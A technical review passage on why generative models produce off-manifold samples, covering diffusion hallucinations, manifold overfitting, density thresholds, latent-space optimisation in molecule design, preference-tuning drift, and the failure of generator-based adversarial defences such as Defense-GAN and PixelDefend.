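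Other recent work builds on the same explanation. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes correcting the score between modes using its second derivatives. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that researchers had observed mode interpolation in earlier generative models, and that not every interpolation is a hallucination, since users sometimes want a combination of attributes that does not appear in the training data.

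### Extra squares, extra fingers and illegal chessboards

The evidence that interpolation is the cause is weaker for images. Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 5,000 black-and-white images with three columns, one that could hold a triangle, one a square and one a pentagon. Each shape appeared with probability one half and never more than once in an image. About 5% of the generated images contained the same shape twice.

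An image with two crisp squares is not a pixel-by-pixel blend of two images with one square each, so it falls outside the paper's definition of mode interpolation. Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. They plotted the activations of the network's narrowest layer in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for visualising high-dimensional data, and the two-square images lay between images with a square at the top and images with a square at the bottom. The plot is only suggestive, because t-SNE does not preserve distances faithfully. A direct test would require changing the internal representation and observing the resulting images.

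They then trained a larger model on 5,000 photographs of hands, all with five fingers and against a plain background. It still produced hands with missing or extra fingers. This makes it less likely that cluttered or partly hidden hands in the training data fully explain the errors. They compare a sixth finger to a second square, but did not show interpolation for hands, even in the internal representation.

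Bhosale and colleagues measured hallucination rates on several image collections, using a model that works on pixels and a latent diffusion model, which works in an autoencoder's compressed space.

| Training images | What counts as a hallucination | Pixel model | Latent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | A classifier's confidence is below 0.98 | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| Three simple shapes | A duplicate, missing or misplaced shape | 29.5% | 7.2% |
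| Four playing cards | Symbols of the wrong number, colour or kind | 22.4% | 17.6% |
| Chessboards | The position breaks the rules of chess | 71.0% | 11.7% |

The rate for shapes is far higher than the 5% that Aithal and colleagues found, partly because the criterion is broader. The chess result is the most relevant to security, because software can check any position and there are about 10⁴⁴ legal ones. A check on local image quality would pass a board with two white kings if every piece and square looked perfect. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a similar domain rule, defining a hallucination as an image whose objects are clear enough to count but appear in a number that never occurs in the training data.

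The penalty for smooth scores lowered the share of illegal chessboards from 71% to 56% for the pixel model and from 11.7% to 9.3% for the latent one. The results on hands are harder to interpret because the paper gives two different rates for the unmodified pixel model, 11.0% and 23.3%.

### A warning signal during sampling

At every step of sampling, a diffusion model implicitly predicts the final image. Aithal and colleagues found that this prediction settles early for ordinary samples but keeps changing for hallucinations. Their detector measures its variance over a window of steps:

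Hal(x) = average of (x̂(i) − x̄)² over the steps i in the window,

where x̂(i) is the prediction at step i and x̄ is the mean prediction. Discarding samples with a high value gave these results:

| Data | Hallucinations removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Clusters on a grid | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The result for hands is based on about 130 images that the researchers labelled themselves. The right window of steps also differs between datasets. It was the last 15 steps for clusters on a line, but steps 850 to 700, counting down from 1,000, for shapes. The researchers acknowledge that the choice is critical, but someone without labelled hallucinations would have little to base it on.

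The filter's usefulness depends on how common hallucinations are. When 5% of the shapes are hallucinations, the filter cuts this to about 0.3%, and half of the images it discards are valid. If only 5 samples in 100,000 are hallucinations, as in the experiment by Bhosale and colleagues, a filter that keeps 98% of valid samples discards about 400 valid ones for every hallucination. These figures are for random samples. Aithal and colleagues did not test whether a search could find low-variance hallucinations.

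The filter did help when each new model was trained on the output of the previous one. Without it, hallucinations became more common with each generation, and by the twentieth the 25 clusters on the grid had almost merged into one. Filtering before each round of training slowed this considerably compared with discarding samples at random.

### Likelihood can grow while the frequencies stay wrong

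*Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) shows that likelihood, the density that a model gives to a point, is an unreliable measure when the data lie on a thin set. Rejecting points with low likelihood is therefore an unreliable safeguard, even for VAEs and normalising flows, which are trained to maximise the likelihood of the data or a lower bound on it.

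Their example has data at only two points, −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The model is a mixture of two narrow Gaussians centred on these points, with standard deviation σ and a weight w on the one at −1. When σ is small, the average log-likelihood is

0.3 ln w + 0.7 ln(1 − w) − ln(σ√(2π)).

The first two terms add up to −0.61 for the correct weight of 0.3 and to −1.19 for a badly wrong weight of 0.8. Halving σ adds 0.69, so the wrong model scores higher than the correct one if its Gaussians are half as wide, and they can be arbitrarily narrow.

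They call this manifold overfitting and prove a general version. Take any smooth distribution on an analytic manifold (analyticity is a strong form of smoothness) of lower dimension than the data space. There is a sequence of densities that approaches this distribution, grows without limit at every point of the manifold, and falls to zero away from it. The chosen distribution need not resemble that of the data, so a model can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood while sampling different parts of the manifold with the wrong frequencies.

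In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples, and a low likelihood on held-out test data reveals it. This check misses manifold overfitting because the test points lie on the same manifold, where the density is high everywhere. More data doesn't help either, since the formula above already assumes infinitely many observations.

The theorem shows that a model can have high likelihood and still get the frequencies wrong, but it doesn't show that training must produce such a model. In the two-point example, the correct weight still gives the highest likelihood at any fixed σ, and a well-behaved optimiser could find it. The evidence that trained models go wrong is experimental. A VAE trained on the two points gave 1 a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.7. On data spread around a circle and densest on the right, an energy-based model (which learns a density up to an unknown constant)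 found the circle but gave the highest density to its top. Adding Gaussian noise to the training data made little difference for VAEs, whose Fréchet inception distance on MNIST was 184 without noise and 186 with it. Models that first learn the manifold and then a density on it, which a later section covers, did better.

A model with this fault may produce few off-manifold samples, since its density is concentrated in the right place, but that density is not a reliable measure of frequency. A safety audit that weights failures by model density could therefore treat a common failure as rare, and a good test likelihood would not reveal the error.

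### The densest images are cartoons and blurs

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched diffusion models for images of unusually high density. Their method samples normally down to a chosen noise level, then stops adding noise and follows only the deterministic part of the sampling equation. If the data were Gaussian, this would produce, with a small error, the most probable clean image given the noisy one. Real images are not Gaussian, so the method does not guarantee the highest density, but on CIFAR-10 none of 512 ordinary samples at each noise level had a higher density than the image it found.

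Stopping the noise at a high level produced blank images, stopping at a moderate level produced images that looked like cartoon drawings, and stopping at a low level produced blurred images. The training sets contained no cartoons. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a latent text-to-image model, behaved similarly even when prompts asked for a photo.

For a model of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, the average negative log-density was 1.01 bits per dimension for ordinary samples and −4.01 for the high-density ones. (Negative values are possible because a density can exceed 1.) Each image has 196,608 dimensions, so the gap of about 5 bits per dimension corresponds to a density about 10²⁹⁷⁰⁰⁰ times as high.

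Karczewski and colleagues also blurred real face photographs from the test set. Blurring always raised the density, and more blur raised it further. Across 1,344 images, the density had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by the size of its compressed PNG file. Much of this correlation is probably due to the blurring, since a seventh of the images were unblurred and the rest had up to six strengths of blur. The correlation may be weaker among ordinary photographs.

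### Density peaks and typical samples

Even an error-free model can give its highest density to images it almost never produces. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, and in a high-dimensional space the region around the peak can have so little volume that samples almost never land there.

A standard Gaussian's density is highest at the centre and falls as exp(−r²/2) with distance r from it. The volume at distance r grows as r^(D−1), where D is the number of dimensions. These two effects balance at a distance of about √D, so almost all samples lie in a thin shell there.

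| Dimensions | Distance from the centre for 99% of samples | Density at the centre, relative to a point at distance √D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 to 3.3 | 2.7 times |
| 784 (an MNIST image) | 26.2 to 29.8 | 10¹⁷⁰ times |
| 196,608 (a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels) | 441.6 to 445.2 | 10⁴²'⁶⁹³ times |

In 784 dimensions, the probability that a sample lands within distance 14 of the centre, halfway in from the shell, is below 10⁻¹⁰⁸. Typical samples lie in the shell. If the Gaussian were a distribution of images, its density would peak at a uniform grey image, and a typical sample would look like static.

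This exposes a weakness in the definition of an off-manifold sample. In the plane, the true density at a point usually indicates how often the true source produces points nearby. In 784 dimensions, the centre of the Gaussian has the highest true density, so it passes the definition's density test, although no sample ever comes near it. The same may apply to the cartoons and blurred faces. Their true density is unknown, so they may be model errors or peaks of the noisy true distribution. Either way, a system would be wrong to treat them as realistic photographs.

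### Foreign data can score higher than the model's own

The same geometry can make data from a different source look more probable than the data on which the model was trained. Suppose that a model has learned a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions perfectly and is then given samples from a Gaussian with the same mean but half the standard deviation. These samples lie about 14 from the mean, and the model assigns them about 10¹²⁸ times the density of its own typical samples. Any density threshold that accepts the model's own data therefore accepts all of the other data too.

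This happens in real models. Karczewski and colleagues cite several groups, including Eric Nalisnick and colleagues, who found that deep generative models can give datasets they were not trained on a higher likelihood than their training data. Nalisnick and colleagues later analysed this in terms of typical samples, which do not have the highest likelihood. Another team found that covering part of an image with a grey patch raises its likelihood under a flow model.

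A related explanation uses the local intrinsic dimension, the number of ways in which an image can vary while remaining an image of the same kind. Karczewski and colleagues take it from work by Hamidreza Kamkari and others, and use it to explain why simple images have high densities. Near a piece of the manifold with dimension d, noise of standard deviation σ gives a density of roughly

p(x) ≈ p_M(x) / (σ√(2π))^(D−d),

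where p_M is the density along the manifold. For σ = 0.05, each dimension fewer multiplies the density by about 8, because the same probability occupies a thinner region.

Suppose one piece of the manifold has dimension 20 and receives almost all samples, while a simpler piece has dimension 10 and receives one sample in a million. If each has a volume of 1 in its own dimension, the simpler piece has about a thousand times the density of the other. A generator can therefore give simple images a very high density and still almost never produce them. Blurring an image raises its density for the same reason, because it removes fine details that could vary.

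### What a density threshold can certify

A threshold on the generator's density cannot catch off-manifold samples in general, because these samples are defined partly by their high density under the generator. Raising the threshold can work for the two arcs in the plane, but in image space it rejects detailed photographs before blank, blurred or cartoon-like images.

Adding an upper limit, so that the density must be close to that of typical samples, rejects the peaks but is still easy to satisfy. A single number cannot establish that a point resembles the data in all the ways that matter. For example, in the 784-dimensional Gaussian, the point whose first coordinate is 28 and whose other coordinates are all zero lies at distance 28 from the origin, so its density is exactly that of a typical sample. But the probability that a given coordinate is at least that far from zero is about 10⁻¹⁷².

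A threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate. If 99% of held-out real images pass, about 99% of future real images from the same source will pass. This does not measure the share of accepted points that are real. Bounding that share for random samples requires knowing the total variation distance between the generator and the true distribution. If the distance is 1% and 99% of the generator's samples pass, at most about 1% of the accepted samples lie where real data have zero probability. Nobody can calculate this distance for natural images, and even if it were small, the bound would not apply to a point chosen by a search instead of drawn at random.

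## Why does optimisation find off-manifold samples that random sampling rarely shows?

Random sampling returns points in proportion to their probability under the generator, whereas an optimiser returns the point with the best score, however improbable. If the score is too high for some off-manifold points, the optimiser can return one of them even though hundreds of random samples would probably include none.

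### Three uses of a generator

The invert-and-classify defence uses a generator G as a projector, to repair a suspicious input x. Its objective is to

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² over z.

The objective measures the distance to the generator's range, not to the real data. In the two-arc example, the point (0, 0.75) is 0.25 away from each arc, but a generator that fills the gap may produce that point exactly, at distance zero. The defence then selects the off-manifold point and returns the input unrepaired. Because the objective has no density term, the result does not depend on how rarely G would produce this point at random.

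A designer or a tester can use the latent space as a search space and look for the best candidate in it:

maximise S(G(z)) over z.

S is a scoring function, often a trained model that estimates a property such as how well a molecule would work as a drug. The optimiser prefers an off-manifold point to the best real candidate if S overestimates the point's value by enough to give it the higher score.

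The generator can also serve as a prior, which holds the result close to realistic data while a reward r pulls it towards something else. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective for this, in which one looks for a new distribution π that maximises

average of r(x) under π − β · KL(π ‖ p_G).

The KL divergence measures how far π departs from the generator's distribution p_G, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises that departure. The best π is proportional to p_G(x) · exp(r(x)/β), so it gives zero density to any point that has zero density under the generator. But off-manifold samples have substantial density under the generator by definition, so the penalty doesn't exclude them.

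Suppose 0.4% of the generator's samples are off the manifold, and all of them have a reward that is higher than every other sample's by the same amount. They make up half of the new distribution once this advantage reaches 5.5β. If only one sample in a million is off the manifold, the advantage must reach 13.8β. Making these samples 4,000 times rarer therefore raises the required advantage by a factor of only 2.5.

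### The best of a thousand draws

The simplest way to search a generator is to draw N samples and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose 0.4% of a generator's samples are off the manifold, the minimum calculated earlier for two equally common pieces when D/L is 0.01. A single draw is almost never off the manifold, but the chance that 1,000 draws include at least one such sample is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰, or 98%.

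Whether an off-manifold sample gets the top score depends on the scorer. If all samples are equally good, differences in score are pure error. If these errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 on the manifold and 5 off it, the highest score among about 996 on-manifold samples is around 3.2. Each off-manifold sample has about a 26% chance of scoring higher, and there are four of them on average. Allowing for variation in their number, the top-scoring draw is off the manifold 64% of the time.

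| Number of draws | At least one off-manifold sample | Top-scoring draw is off the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 33% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 64% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | over 99.9% |

A more thorough search therefore makes the result less trustworthy, though the exact figures depend on the assumptions. If real samples also differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of 1, while off-manifold samples are all of average quality, the figure for 1,000 draws falls from 64% to 51%. If the error is only twice as large off the manifold as on it, instead of five times, the figure is about 20%, which is still fifty times the share of off-manifold samples among random draws.

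### Why the scorer errs off the manifold

A scorer's training loss depends only on the scores it gives to real training examples. Two scorers that agree on all real data therefore have the same training loss, even if they differ widely off the manifold. They also have the same error on held-out test data, because those data lie on the manifold too. Off-manifold scores are a by-product of the scorer's architecture and training, and may be too high or too low.

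A small example has real items on a line, in two clusters from −3 to −2 and from 2 to 3. The true quality of an item at x is 5 − |x|, so the best real items have a quality of 3 and sit at the inner edges of the clusters. Fitting a parabola to the real items by least squares gives

S(x) = 3.76 − 0.20x².

This scorer is accurate to within 0.04 on every real item, but its maximum is 3.76 at x = 0, in the middle of the gap. Quality rises towards the gap from both sides, and a smooth curve continues that trend into the gap, where there are no data to correct it.

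### Gradient search needs only that the points exist

Picking the best of N random draws can select an off-manifold sample only if the generator happens to produce one. A gradient search doesn't depend on such a chance draw. It starts from a latent vector z, computes the direction in which the score S(G(z)) rises, takes a step that way and repeats.

If the parabola scores the output of a generator with a single latent number z, and that output always increases with z, the score rises towards the value of z that produces x = 0, wherever the search begins. With small enough steps, every search ends in the middle of the gap. Even if the generator is so steep that only one random draw in a million lands between the clusters, a search that repeatedly halves the interval from z = −3 to z = 3, using the sign of the slope to choose which half to keep, gets there in about 22 halvings.

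A gradient search can miss off-manifold points if it stops at a local maximum on the manifold, stalls where the output hardly changes with z, or steps over a narrow off-manifold region. But a point's low probability under the generator does not by itself prevent the search from finding it.

### A search for drugs that returned broken molecules

The best-documented case comes from chemistry. In *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules* (2016), Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues trained a VAE on 250,000 drug-like molecules written in SMILES, a notation that describes a molecule as a string of characters. For example, C1CCCCC1 describes a ring of six carbon atoms. Without the final 1, the ring doesn't close and the string doesn't describe a molecule.

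They fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and its uncertainty, to estimate a molecule's quality from its latent vector. They then searched the latent space for the vector with the best predicted quality and decoded it. This search found molecules with better scores than random search or a genetic algorithm did. But they warned that an autoencoder's latent space may contain large "dead areas" that decode to invalid strings. The share of newly generated strings that were valid ranged from 70% to less than 1%, and they used chemistry software to discard the invalid ones.

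*Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design* (Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato, 2017) tested whether the search was heading into these dead areas. It compared sets of 50 latent vectors, decoding each vector 500 times. Some sets contained the latent vectors of training molecules, shifted by 1%, 10% or 50%, and one contained vectors chosen by the search. The share of valid molecules fell with distance from the training data and was lowest for the vectors chosen by the search. Far from the data, the decoder often produced methane, which SMILES writes as the single letter C, the most common character in the notation.

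In their main experiment, the search chose 1,000 latent vectors, and fewer than 5% decoded to a valid molecule with a string of more than five characters. When they added a constraint that steered the search away from vectors unlikely to decode properly, the share rose to over 80%. This overstates the gain, because the constrained search may have found the same molecules repeatedly, and it found only modestly more unique new ones. The new molecules did improve in quality, with their average score on one measure of drug-likeness rising from the 11th to the 79th percentile of the training data.

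The search method is part of the explanation. Both groups used Bayesian optimisation, which commonly picks the candidate with the highest expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting a shortfall as zero. Suppose one candidate close to the data has a predicted score equal to the best so far, with an uncertainty of 0.1. Another, far from the data, has a predicted score 1 lower, with an uncertainty of 1. The expected improvement is 0.04 for the first and 0.08 for the second. The search chooses the distant candidate because its score is so uncertain. Even accurate uncertainty estimates can therefore lead a search off the manifold.

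*Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS* (Moss, Ober and Diethe, 2025) attributes these failures to the usual practice of searching a box around the centre of the latent space. Most of them probably don't come from borders between clusters. In 56 dimensions, the number that Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato used, 99% of vectors from a standard Gaussian have a length between 5.7 and 9.3. A random point in a box from −3 to 3 in every dimension has a length of about 13. Each of its coordinates is plausible on its own, but a VAE that matches its Gaussian prior would have had hardly any training examples near that point.

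The problem persisted into the mid-2020s. A newer notation, SELFIES, eliminates syntax errors by guaranteeing that every string describes a molecule. But Ronen, Humayun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating over-exploration in latent space optimization using LES* that many of the molecules found by such searches still fail basic quality filters, which chemists use to reject compounds that are unstable or hard to make. They also used 22 VAEs for molecules and arithmetic expressions to test whether the density of the latent prior identifies regions that decode properly. When they compared a latent vector that decoded properly with one that did not, the first had the higher prior density only 29% of the time on average, below the 50% expected by chance.

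Moss and colleagues propose using the VAE as a prior instead of a search space. Their method fits the scorer to molecules rather than latent vectors, then samples molecules from the VAE conditional on their beating the best score so far. They report better candidates when few evaluations are possible. This avoids searching the box, but conditioning on a better score still favours any molecule that the scorer overrates.

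Invalid molecules are a fairly harmless kind of off-manifold sample. Software can detect a broken string with very little computation, so the main harm is wasted evaluations. A defence for photographs has no equivalent check.

### Manifold drift in preference optimisation

In the examples so far, an optimiser searched a fixed generator. Han and colleagues study what happens when the optimiser changes the generator's weights. They use flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. Flow-matching models learn a velocity at every point and time, and generate data by moving noise along these velocities.

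Preference optimisation adjusts such a model using pairs of samples, one preferred and one rejected. The common method for flow models, FlowDPO, minimises

−log σ(−β(Δ_w − Δ_l)),

where σ is the logistic function. Δ_w is the increase in the model's velocity error on the preferred sample since the adjustment began, and Δ_l is the increase on the rejected sample. A smaller error on the preferred sample lowers the loss, but so does a larger error on the rejected one. There are many ways to make an error larger, and the loss does not require the resulting samples to be realistic. Han and colleagues use the term "manifold drift" for a tuned model whose samples leave the set that the original model produced.

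They tested this on a curved surface in three dimensions with two bumps and a dip between them. They first trained a small network to generate points on the surface, then trained it for 10,000 steps to prefer the bumps to the dip, and drew 10,000 samples. A sample counted as preferred if its horizontal position was that of a bump, whatever its height. It counted as on the manifold if its height was within 0.15 of the surface.

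| Method | Samples in the preferred region | Samples on the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, β = 1 | 92% | 0% |
| FlowDPO, β = 10 | 77% | 3% |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 43% | 88% |
| FlowDPO, β = 1, with a penalty for changing the velocities | 52% | 87% |
| Further training on preferred samples only | 94% | 88% |
| ThermoDPO-weighted, β = 1 | 93% | 92% |

With β = 1, FlowDPO achieved nearly the highest preference score in the table, but none of its samples were valid. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original, which stopped samples from drifting off the manifold but also prevented most of the improvement in score. The amount of drift depends on the surface. At β = 1, 59% of samples stayed on the manifold when it was a flat plane, and 28% did when it was a cylinder.

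The proposed remedy, ThermoDPO, adds a term to the loss that grows with the error on the preferred sample, which penalises the model for getting worse on that sample while it gets worse on the rejected one. In the toy experiment, this kept the shares of preferred and on-manifold samples high. But training only on the preferred samples did almost as well, and with 100,000 steps instead of 10,000 it reached 98% preferred and 97% on the manifold.

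The accompanying theorem is weaker evidence than the experiment. It states that a small enough training step moves a sample off the original manifold if the sample's displacement has a component perpendicular to the manifold. This assumes that the original model's outputs form a surface with fewer dimensions than the data space. But a flow with Gaussian noise and a Lipschitz velocity field can reach every point in the data space, so no direction is perpendicular to its outputs, and by the paper's definition it could never drift. The definition also counts any gap samples that the original model already produced as on the manifold.

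Han and colleagues then tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5-M, a text-to-image model, to render text correctly. For each of 1,000 prompts, they generated 64 images, ranked them with text-recognition software and kept one preferred and one rejected image. This reward measures only the text in the image. At the stronger of two guidance settings, which control how closely the image follows the prompt, FlowDPO raised the text score from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered a measure of whether the right objects appear from 0.63 to 0.46 and a predicted human preference score from 8.68 to 6.83. ThermoDPO raised all three, to 0.87, 0.65 and 9.46.

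The results at the weaker setting are less clear. There, FlowDPO raised the text score from 0.36 to 0.93 and the predicted human preference from 5.38 to 7.18, with only a small loss on the measure of objects. Training on preferred images alone again did well, and at the stronger setting it beat ThermoDPO on every measure except the text score. The human evaluation covered 30 prompts, and one author did all the rating. Nobody can measure distance from the manifold of real photographs, so the evidence that the lower scores come from drift is indirect.

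### When optimisation does no such harm

The argument depends on the scorer overrating at least some off-manifold points. If its errors in the best-of-1,000 example have a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, the winner is off the manifold only 0.4% of the time, the same as a random draw. If the standard deviation off the manifold stays at 5 but the scorer is pessimistic, rating samples there 10 points too low on average, the winner is off the manifold 1.6% of the time instead of 64%.

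*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) describes a way to train a pessimistic scorer by running gradient ascent on it during training and lowering the scores of the inputs this reaches. Under certain assumptions, the trained scorer gives a lower bound on the true value for the inputs that the optimiser encounters, but a different optimiser may reach other inputs. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) similarly criticises existing methods for identifying unfamiliar inputs through a particular scorer or search procedure, which may miss others.

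Pessimism can also stop a search from finding something new. *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty* (2021) notes that a search sometimes has to go far from the VAE's prior to find the best objects, and a scorer that marks down everything unfamiliar would reject them. Constraints on the search, covered in a later section, involve the same trade-off.

When the generator serves as a projector, an accurate score does not prevent off-manifold samples. The distance ‖G(z) − x‖² is exact for every point, on or off the manifold, and optimisation selects the off-manifold point because it is closer to the input. Whether this does harm depends on the classifier that receives the repaired input, which was also trained only on real data.

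## What happened to defences that project inputs onto a generator?

From 2017, researchers proposed several defences that use a generator to repair an input before a classifier labels it. By 2019, attacks had cut the accuracy of the best-known defences to below 10%. These attacks are strong evidence that the defences failed, but much weaker evidence that off-manifold samples caused the failure.

### Invert-and-classify, step by step

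Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, describe invert-and-classify as a procedure with three steps:

1. Choose a starting latent vector z, usually at random, and use gradient descent to reduce the distance ‖G(z) − x‖ between the generator's output and the input x.
2. If the final output is still further from x than a tolerance η, reject the input as unnatural.
3. Otherwise, give the classifier the final output instead of x, and return its label.

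Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, so implementations usually try several starting vectors and keep the output closest to x. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) used a GAN as the generator and ran 200 steps from each of 10 random starts.

PixelDefend (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses a PixelCNN as its generator. A PixelCNN produces an image one pixel at a time by choosing among 256 brightness levels, with probabilities that depend on the earlier pixels. The defence adjusts the input pixel by pixel, looking for the most probable image within a fixed distance of it. Defense-GAN instead minimises the distance to the input by searching over a latent vector, which a PixelCNN does not have.

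Both defences rely on the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie where real data are improbable. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains the argument for PixelDefend in terms of covariate shift, where the classifier receives inputs from a different distribution than the one it was trained on. Moving an input back to a probable region should then let the classifier handle it reliably.

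### What has to be true for the repair to work

This reasoning needs four premises:

- The classifier is right everywhere on the data manifold.
- The altered input is still closer to the correct piece of the manifold than to any other.
- The generator can produce every point of the manifold and no others.
- The search finds the closest point that the generator can produce.

In the two-arc example, suppose again that an attacker moves (0, 1) down to (0, 0.8). The upper arc is 0.2 away and the lower one 0.3, so a perfect projector returns the point to (0, 1). If the generator also produces points in the gap between the arcs, the third premise fails and the projector leaves the point at (0, 0.8). The first premise fails if the classifier mislabels a short stretch of the upper arc. The attacker can then move the point along the arc to (0.2, 0.98), and even a projector with a perfect generator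 will leave it there.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) supports the hypothesis behind the defences, finding that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. But it also finds adversarial examples within an approximation of the manifold, which is evidence against the defences' first premise, and concludes that robustness to these is essentially the same as generalisation. A classifier that mislabels some ordinary test images therefore also has weak spots on the manifold, which projection does not remove. An attacker can also use a generator to create a misleading image from scratch. The survey *Generative Models for Security* (2021) notes that such images may defeat Defense-GAN because they contain no explicit perturbation to remove.

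The fourth premise conflicts with how people used Defense-GAN. A longer search can reproduce the adversarial noise along with the digit, so stopping early may protect the classifier better than finding the closest point. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers of steps and restarts are critical and may be hard to choose without knowing the attack. They also warn that a poorly trained GAN lowers accuracy on both clean and altered images.

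### Jang's experiments in the plane

Jang and colleagues tested whether a generator that fills the gaps makes invert-and-classify worse. They used three planar datasets: two moons, three interleaved spirals, and two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 0.5. They drew 1,000 training points from each curve, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and standardised the data so that each coordinate had a variance of 1. They used Real NVP flows as generators.

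One kind of flow, which they call class-ignorant, had a latent distribution with one Gaussian fewer than the number of classes. The other kind, called class-aware, had one Gaussian per class, and its training loss required each Gaussian to produce the data of its own class:

loss = average over classes i of [average of −log p_i(x) over the training points of class i],

where p_i is the density of the flow's output when the latent vector comes from Gaussian i. In plots of the superlevel sets at 0.01, the class-ignorant flows joined separate curves and the class-aware flows kept them apart.

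A flow can produce every point in the plane, so the closest output to any input is the input itself. Jang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for improbable latent vectors. For an altered input x̂, they minimised

‖G(z) − x̂‖ + α(M − p_Z(z)),

where p_Z is the latent density, M is its maximum, and α is 1. Each search took 100 steps from a random start. For the class-aware flow, they ran one search per class, starting from that class's Gaussian, and kept the output closest to the input.

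To create the altered inputs, they moved 100 points from each curve by 0.2 at right angles to the curve, once in each direction. The curves are at least 0.5 apart in the original units, so a perfect projector would return almost every point to where it started. The table gives the mean distance between the defence's output and the original point, with the standard deviation across test points in brackets.

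| Dataset | Class-ignorant flow | Class-aware flow |
|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 0.647 (0.666) | 0.148 (0.208) |
| Spirals | 1.523 (1.338) | 0.443 (0.440) |
| Circles | 0.699 (0.491) | 0.180 (0.259) |

Class information cut the defence's mean error by more than 70% on every dataset, but the class-aware defence was only slightly better than doing nothing on the moons and circles, and worse on the spirals. The attack moved each point 0.2 from its original position, so doing nothing would give an error of 0.2. The class-ignorant defence left points three to eight times that far from their original positions.

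This comparison assumes that the errors and the perturbation are in the same units, which Jang and colleagues do not specify. If they moved the points before standardising and measured the errors afterwards, the error with no defence would be between 0.23 and 0.40 on the moons, 0.36 on the circles and 0.12 on the spirals. The class-ignorant defence would still be worse than no defence on all three datasets.

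If the errors are in standardised units, its result on the spirals is no better than a random guess. The mean and standard deviation give a root-mean-square error of 2.03, and the root-mean-square distance between two points drawn at random from any standardised planar dataset is 2.

### Why the table does not isolate topology

A filled gap cannot explain errors this large. For the two moons, the class-ignorant flow's latent density, and therefore the penalty, is at most 1/(2π), or about 0.16. Returning the input unchanged gives an objective of at most 0.16, so the best solution's objective can be no higher. The best solution must then lie within 0.16 of the input and within 0.36 of the original point (or 0.56, if the perturbation was in the original units). The mean error was 0.647, so many searches must have ended far from the best solution.

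A likely reason is that the searches were too short. Their optimiser, Adam, usually moves each latent coordinate by no more than the learning rate at each step, here 0.01, so 100 steps move each coordinate by at most about 1. If the starting vector and the correct one are both drawn from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, at least one of their coordinates differs by more than 1 about 73% of the time. In the class-aware flow for the two moons, each latent Gaussian had a standard deviation of 0.5, which reduces this figure to 29%.

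The strength of the penalty also differed. With the class-ignorant flow, the penalty for leaving a point alone is at most 0.16, which is less than the penalty for moving it the 0.2 needed to restore it exactly. A perfect search would therefore never repair the point fully. The class-aware flow has narrower Gaussians with a peak density of about 0.64, so a full repair can be the best solution. The class-aware defence had more starting points, shorter distances to cover and a stronger penalty, as well as a generator that left the gap empty.

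Jang and colleagues themselves identify bad starting points as one of two causes of failure, along with searches that end off the manifold. In a further experiment, they gave both defences the same number of starts, placed each in front of a deliberately overfitted classifier, and plotted the resulting class regions in the plane. The class-aware version looked closer than the other did to a version with direct access to the true curves. This comparison is fairer, but they report it only as pictures, and the defences still differ in penalty and latent distance.

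The main table also measures distance rather than accuracy, so a point that moves along the correct curve counts as an error even if the classifier still labels it correctly. The perturbations were not aimed at any classifier, and none of the experiments used images.

Class-aware training is also limited because it needs labels and assumes that each class forms one connected piece. One class-aware flow, described earlier, still joined the two moons when its latent Gaussians lay side by side. Jang and colleagues explain that a flow moves the latent clusters towards the data continuously. Clusters that start on the left and right have to move around each other to reach an upper and a lower arc without becoming entangled.

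### The attacks on PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them, including PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, relied on "obfuscated gradients". Most attacks follow a gradient to find a change that fools the classifier. A defence obfuscates the gradient if it makes the gradient useless to attackers without removing the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Projection can have this effect because the gradient must pass through a long chain of optimisation steps.

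In the original evaluation of Defense-GAN, an attack that could change the image by any amount fooled the most vulnerable version only 30% of the time. Such an attack can replace the image with a different digit, so a working one should always succeed. The low success rate suggested that the attack was failing to optimise, not that the defence was robust.

Athalye and colleagues tested PixelDefend on CIFAR-10, allowing each colour value to change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The claimed accuracy under these conditions was 46%, but their adaptive attack reduced it to 9%. They replaced PixelDefend's original generator with a closely related one, PixelCNN++, because a trained version was available. Adding PixelDefend to a classifier already trained on adversarial examples gave no extra robustness.

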